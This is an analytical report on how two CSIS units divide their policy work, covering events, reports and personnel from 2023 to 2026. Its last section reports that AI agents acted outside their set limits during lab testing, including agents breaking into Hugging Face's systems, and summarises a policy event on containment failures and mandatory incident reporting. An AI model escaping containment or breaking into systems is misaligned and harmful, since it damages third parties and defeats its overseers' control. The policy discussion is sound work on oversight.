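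Kuntz's June 2025 report, *Artificial Intelligence and War*, instead covers how military AI systems can fail. Kuntz worked at the Defense Department for more than 30 years and now teaches AI policy at Georgetown University. According to her, AI errors generally come from flaws in the training data, the workings of the algorithm, or a user who misreads the result. She wanted the Pentagon to develop tools to measure and reduce such errors, especially in sensitive uses, so that its weapons would be effective and comply with the law of war.

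The report closely fits the Center's remit, since CSIS says the Center studies how the Pentagon can "responsibly accelerate AI adoption". But CSIS lists Kuntz as an adjunct fellow of the Program, and the Smith Richardson Foundation funded the report, so the Program probably produced it, although CSIS does not name a publishing unit on the report's page. This may be because Kuntz was working with CSIS before the Center existed. In July 2022, she published a CSIS report on genetics and discussed it on a podcast with Lewis, and she seems to have kept her affiliation when she turned to AI.

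### Where the boundaries hold

CSIS at one point listed four resident staff for the Program and sixteen non-resident affiliates, including Kuntz and Whyman. Because the staff is so small, the Program's subjects probably depend a good deal on what its affiliates want to write about.

The units' latest output roughly shows how far each strays from its remit. Of the Program's ten latest items in late November 2026, four dealt with AI or its supply chain: the memory chip event, the Nvidia commentary, and pieces on deepfakes and the physical security of data. The other six were about antitrust, a cryptocurrency theft, Starlink in Ukraine, and an FCC list of restricted equipment. Of the Center's ten latest items at the end of October, nine were about AI, data centers or drones, and the tenth was about a U.S.-China summit.

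The Program is still largely alone in covering telecommunications, antitrust and digital assets, as the Center is in covering rules for AI developers, international AI governance and drones. The division is less settled for military AI beyond drones, because of Kuntz. The two units have no clear division in practice on chips, data centers, or AI and cybersecurity, the last of which is the subject of CSIS events in July and August 2026.

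## Events and publications the two units have shared

Pearl and Mehta both spoke at the CSIS events on AI and cybersecurity in July and August 2026, but CSIS did not name the Program and the Center as joint hosts of either. The Department hosted the July event, and people from both units took part. The Center hosted the August event with an outside partner and invited Pearl as a panelist. CSIS does not appear to have named both units as hosts of any event between 2023 and 2025.

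The table lists these two events, a 2024 report that both units contributed to, and two earlier events in which only the Center visibly took part.

| Date | Event or publication | Host or publisher | Program's part | Center's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 21, 2023 | Senator Schumer's speech on AI | CSIS, with the Center | None listed | Allen questioned Schumer |
| October 29, 2024 | Report on economic security | The Department | Essay by Lewis | Essay by Allen |
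| July 30, 2025 | Michael Kratsios on the White House AI plan | The Center | None listed | Allen interviewed Kratsios |
| July 15, 2026 | AI in cyber defense | The Department | Pearl and Williams moderated; Kuntz spoke | Mehta spoke |
| August 24, 2026 | AI agents escaping containment | The Center and the Institute for Law and AI | Pearl spoke | Mehta moderated |

### Separate events, 2023 to 2025

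Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, presented his plan for AI legislation at CSIS in June 2023. The host was probably CSIS as a whole, since CSIS's chair, Thomas Pritzker, introduced him, according to the transcript (CSIS 2023), and the contact on the CSIS event page worked in congressional affairs, not at the Center. Allen asked the questions after the speech and thanked Schumer on behalf of both CSIS and the Center, which was then eleven weeks old. Lewis does not appear in the transcript.

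Schumer called his plan the SAFE Innovation Framework. Innovation was to be its "North Star", but he thought the public would turn against AI without safeguards. SAFE stood for security, which included protecting jobs; accountability; the foundations of democracy, especially elections; and explainability. Explainability would require companies to tell users in simple terms why a system gave a particular answer, without revealing their algorithms. Schumer thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI, so he planned a series of "AI insight forums" for that fall, where developers, scientists, workers and skeptics would argue over the main problems in one room.

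Allen called the plan "a genuine landmark in the history of American politics" and did not challenge it, but he asked how it compared with foreign laws. He recalled that CSIS had hosted Dragos Tudorache, a co-author of the European Union's AI Act, in the same room about a year earlier. The AI Governance Project, which Allen then ran, may have arranged that visit. Schumer replied that no foreign proposal had captured the world's imagination. He expected legislation to take months, not years, a forecast that proved much less accurate than Whyman's.

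The morning after the speech, the Program held its own event on moving the federal government to cloud computing, according to CSIS's newsletter *The Evening* (2023). One week's calendar is weak evidence that the units divide their work, but they also worked separately on the Trump administration's AI plan in July 2025. Allen had no part in the commentary by Pearl, Lewis and others. He discussed the plan at a July 30 event with Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025) lists only the Center as host. CSIS was already calling Allen the Center's senior adviser by then, more than three months before Mehta became director.

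The Department took part in at least one of the Center's events in this period. Girishankar gave the opening remarks when Allen, still the Center's director, interviewed the head of the AI company Scale AI, according to the agenda in CSIS's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership*.

The lack of a jointly hosted event does not rule out informal cooperation. CSIS often credits an event to a single unit, as it did for all three events that the 2023 newsletter listed for the day after Schumer's speech. On its AI topic page, CSIS lists both units as related programs, along with the Department and the Futures Lab, a unit on the defense side of CSIS, but this shows only that all four work on AI.

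### Allen and Lewis on export controls

Allen and Lewis were still running the two units when they each wrote an essay for the Department's first report, CSIS's *Staying Ahead in the Global Technology Race* (2024). The report came out a week before the presidential election and offered advice to the winner. It has thirteen essays, according to the Department's newsletter, CSIS's *The Economic Security Spotlight*. Allen's essay is in the first part, on protecting sensitive technologies, and Lewis's is in the fourth, on global governance.

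Allen's essay *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* defends the October 2022 chip controls on much the same grounds as his report of that month, and adds that they reversed more than 25 years of policy toward China. His main complaint is that the US government was not paying to enforce them.

American companies designed more than 90 percent of the AI chips in Chinese data centers, so Allen thought the export controls could put China's future as an AI power in doubt. But BIS, the Commerce Department agency that enforces them, had fewer than 600 employees and just under $200 million to police all American exports with both civil and military uses, including those that might reach Russia or Iran. He cited reporting by the technology publication The Information that found at least eight networks smuggling AI chips into China, each with deals worth more than $100 million.

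Allen had made much the same complaint in 2022. He and his co-authors requested an extra $44.6 million a year then, which would have been more than a fifth of the 2024 budget. His new proposal was to involve the intelligence agencies. Declassified CIA documents showed that the agencies had successfully helped enforce export controls during the Cold War, and Allen wanted the government to rebuild that capability. He also wanted allies to share what they had learned, align their controls and pay for enforcement, but he covered this only in a short paragraph at the end.

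Lewis's essay *Building A Tech Alliance* is entirely about allies. Lewis, who had once led the American delegation to an expert group of the Wassenaar Arrangement, thought that the arrangement no longer suited its purpose. Its members, who included Russia, had created it for the period just after the Cold War. He wanted to keep the arrangement and supplement it with a new alliance that would take measures beyond export controls. He thought the alliance should start with the G7 and later add countries such as Australia, South Korea and the Netherlands.

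Lewis expected Europe to be the main difficulty. Japan and Australia were ready to work with the United States, but many European officials wanted "tech sovereignty", which in his account meant independence from both America and China. An alliance needed a problem that all its members wanted to solve, and he did not think preserving American dominance was one. A crusade against China would not appeal to everyone in Europe or Asia either. He suggested the members also develop new technologies together, though he expected hard arguments over funding and intellectual property.

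Lewis advised that the president, or failing that the secretary of state or treasury, make the proposal, because foreign governments had not traditionally thought the Commerce Department important enough. A discussion paper should follow at once, ideally written with Japan and a European G7 member, setting out which technologies the alliance covered, who could join, and how much money and staff membership would require. Even so, he thought an agreement might take years.

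Girishankar treated the two arguments as complementary in his introduction, *Resolving the Emerging Economic Security Trilemma*. He wrote that a stronger Commerce Department was necessary but would not be enough without the alliance Lewis proposed. This is fair up to a point, since Allen and Lewis both wanted to limit China's access to advanced technology and thought the United States needed its allies to do so.

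They differed over how to win those allies' support. Allen justified the controls by their effect on China's power and its AI industry, which is close to the appeal Lewis expected to fail in Europe. The allies that make chipmaking equipment would also lose sales by joining controls designed to set China back, so they would need a better reason than American leadership. Allen's essay did not offer one. Lewis did not discuss BIS or smuggling, and an alliance with weak enforcement would not stop the networks Allen described.

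Girishankar argued that a government could pursue any two of three aims (promoting its own industry, protecting its technology and working closely with partners) only by giving up some of the third. By that reasoning, if Washington tightened its controls and also built Lewis's alliance, it would have to give up some of the support for American industry that the second part of the report recommends. The report's plainest disagreement over export controls came from Scott Kennedy, another contributor, who warned that defensive measures against China were straining the economic order the United States had built.

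### Cyber defense, July 2026

The Department was the named host of CSIS's *The Future of AI-Driven Cyber Defense* (2026), but most of the CSIS speakers came from the Program. Pearl opened the July 15 event and moderated the second panel. His deputy, Lauryn Williams, moderated the first. Mehta was the only speaker from the Center.

The first panel covered the current state of AI in cyber defense. Williams questioned Michael Duffy, the federal government's acting chief information security officer; Jay Gazlay of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency; Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy; and Nicole Isaac of the network equipment company Cisco. Pearl's panel, on building resilience, consisted of Mehta, Kuntz, Patricia Ephraim Eke of Microsoft and Chris Cornillie of Google.

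CSIS planned for the speakers to discuss the use of AI to detect intrusions, analyze threats and respond to attacks "at machine speed", along with attackers' use of the same technology. It also listed the risks that automated responses might escalate a conflict, that AI systems might be unreliable when the stakes were high, and that the work of security staff would change. The Program's 2018 report had raised a similar concern about the speed of military command.

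Google.org, Google's charitable arm, paid for the event. Half of the six outside speakers worked for Google, Cisco or Microsoft, which all sell security software and would gain from greater government use of AI in cyber defense. CSIS disclosed the funding, and two serving officials on the first panel represented the government as the customer. But none of the outside speakers came from a group known mainly for criticizing the technology.

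The choice of speakers followed the division between the units fairly closely. The Program, which had worked on cybersecurity for two decades, ran the discussion. Mehta, with his background at AI companies, could speak about the models.

### AI agents escaping containment, August 2026

In the weeks after the July event, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had acted outside the limits set for them during testing. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Center and the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research organization, responded with a two-hour event on August 24, CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026). CSIS and the Center paid for the event from general funds, not sponsorship.

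Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat on the House cybersecurity subcommittee, gave the keynote. Ian Reynolds of Hugging Face then explained the attack on his company. None of the listed speakers came from the organizations whose agents had escaped. On the policy panel, Mehta questioned Pearl, reversing their roles from July. Mehta also questioned Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's work on American policy.

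In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary published that day, Mehta (2026) saw deep flaws in the leading AI companies' cybersecurity and in the government's oversight of AI. The Program usually works on the first problem and the Center on the second, which helps to explain why Mehta would want Pearl on the panel.

*Out of Bounds*, a short summary from the Mexican university UDLAP, ends with three recommendations: enforceable standards for containing AI systems, mandatory reports when a system escapes during testing, and stronger evaluation requirements. These may well be Mehta's, since the summary cites only his commentary. But it does not attribute them to him directly, and its account of the incidents closely resembles CSIS's announcement of the event, so the university's writers may have added some recommendations of their own.

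Mandatory reporting was a major topic of the panel, which spent about twelve of its 55 minutes on incident reports, according to the timestamps in CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*. That part covered the limits of the current rules, how to make companies comply, and how to prevent abuse of a reporting system. The panel also discussed legal liability for crimes committed by AI agents, protection from liability for companies that take precautions, and the shortage of technical staff in government. Competition with China took up less than four minutes. The Center reissued the discussion on its *AI Policy Podcast*, which Mehta had taken over in May after Allen announced in April that he was leaving CSIS, according to the podcast's episode list.

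Arnold wanted Congress or the administration to go well beyond the voluntary reports companies had made. In a statement from LawAI (2026), Arnold called for mandatory reporting backed by the power to investigate serious incidents, more information about how companies use their models internally, and a government able to respond before the next major incident.

Neither CSIS's episode notes nor LawAI's account gives Pearl's position on these proposals. His background suggests he had most to offer on how the government can help network defenders and what AI-written code means for their work, two other topics in the notes. The episode's reading list also includes a CSIS commission on staffing the military's cyber forces, a subject much closer to the Program's work than to the Center's.
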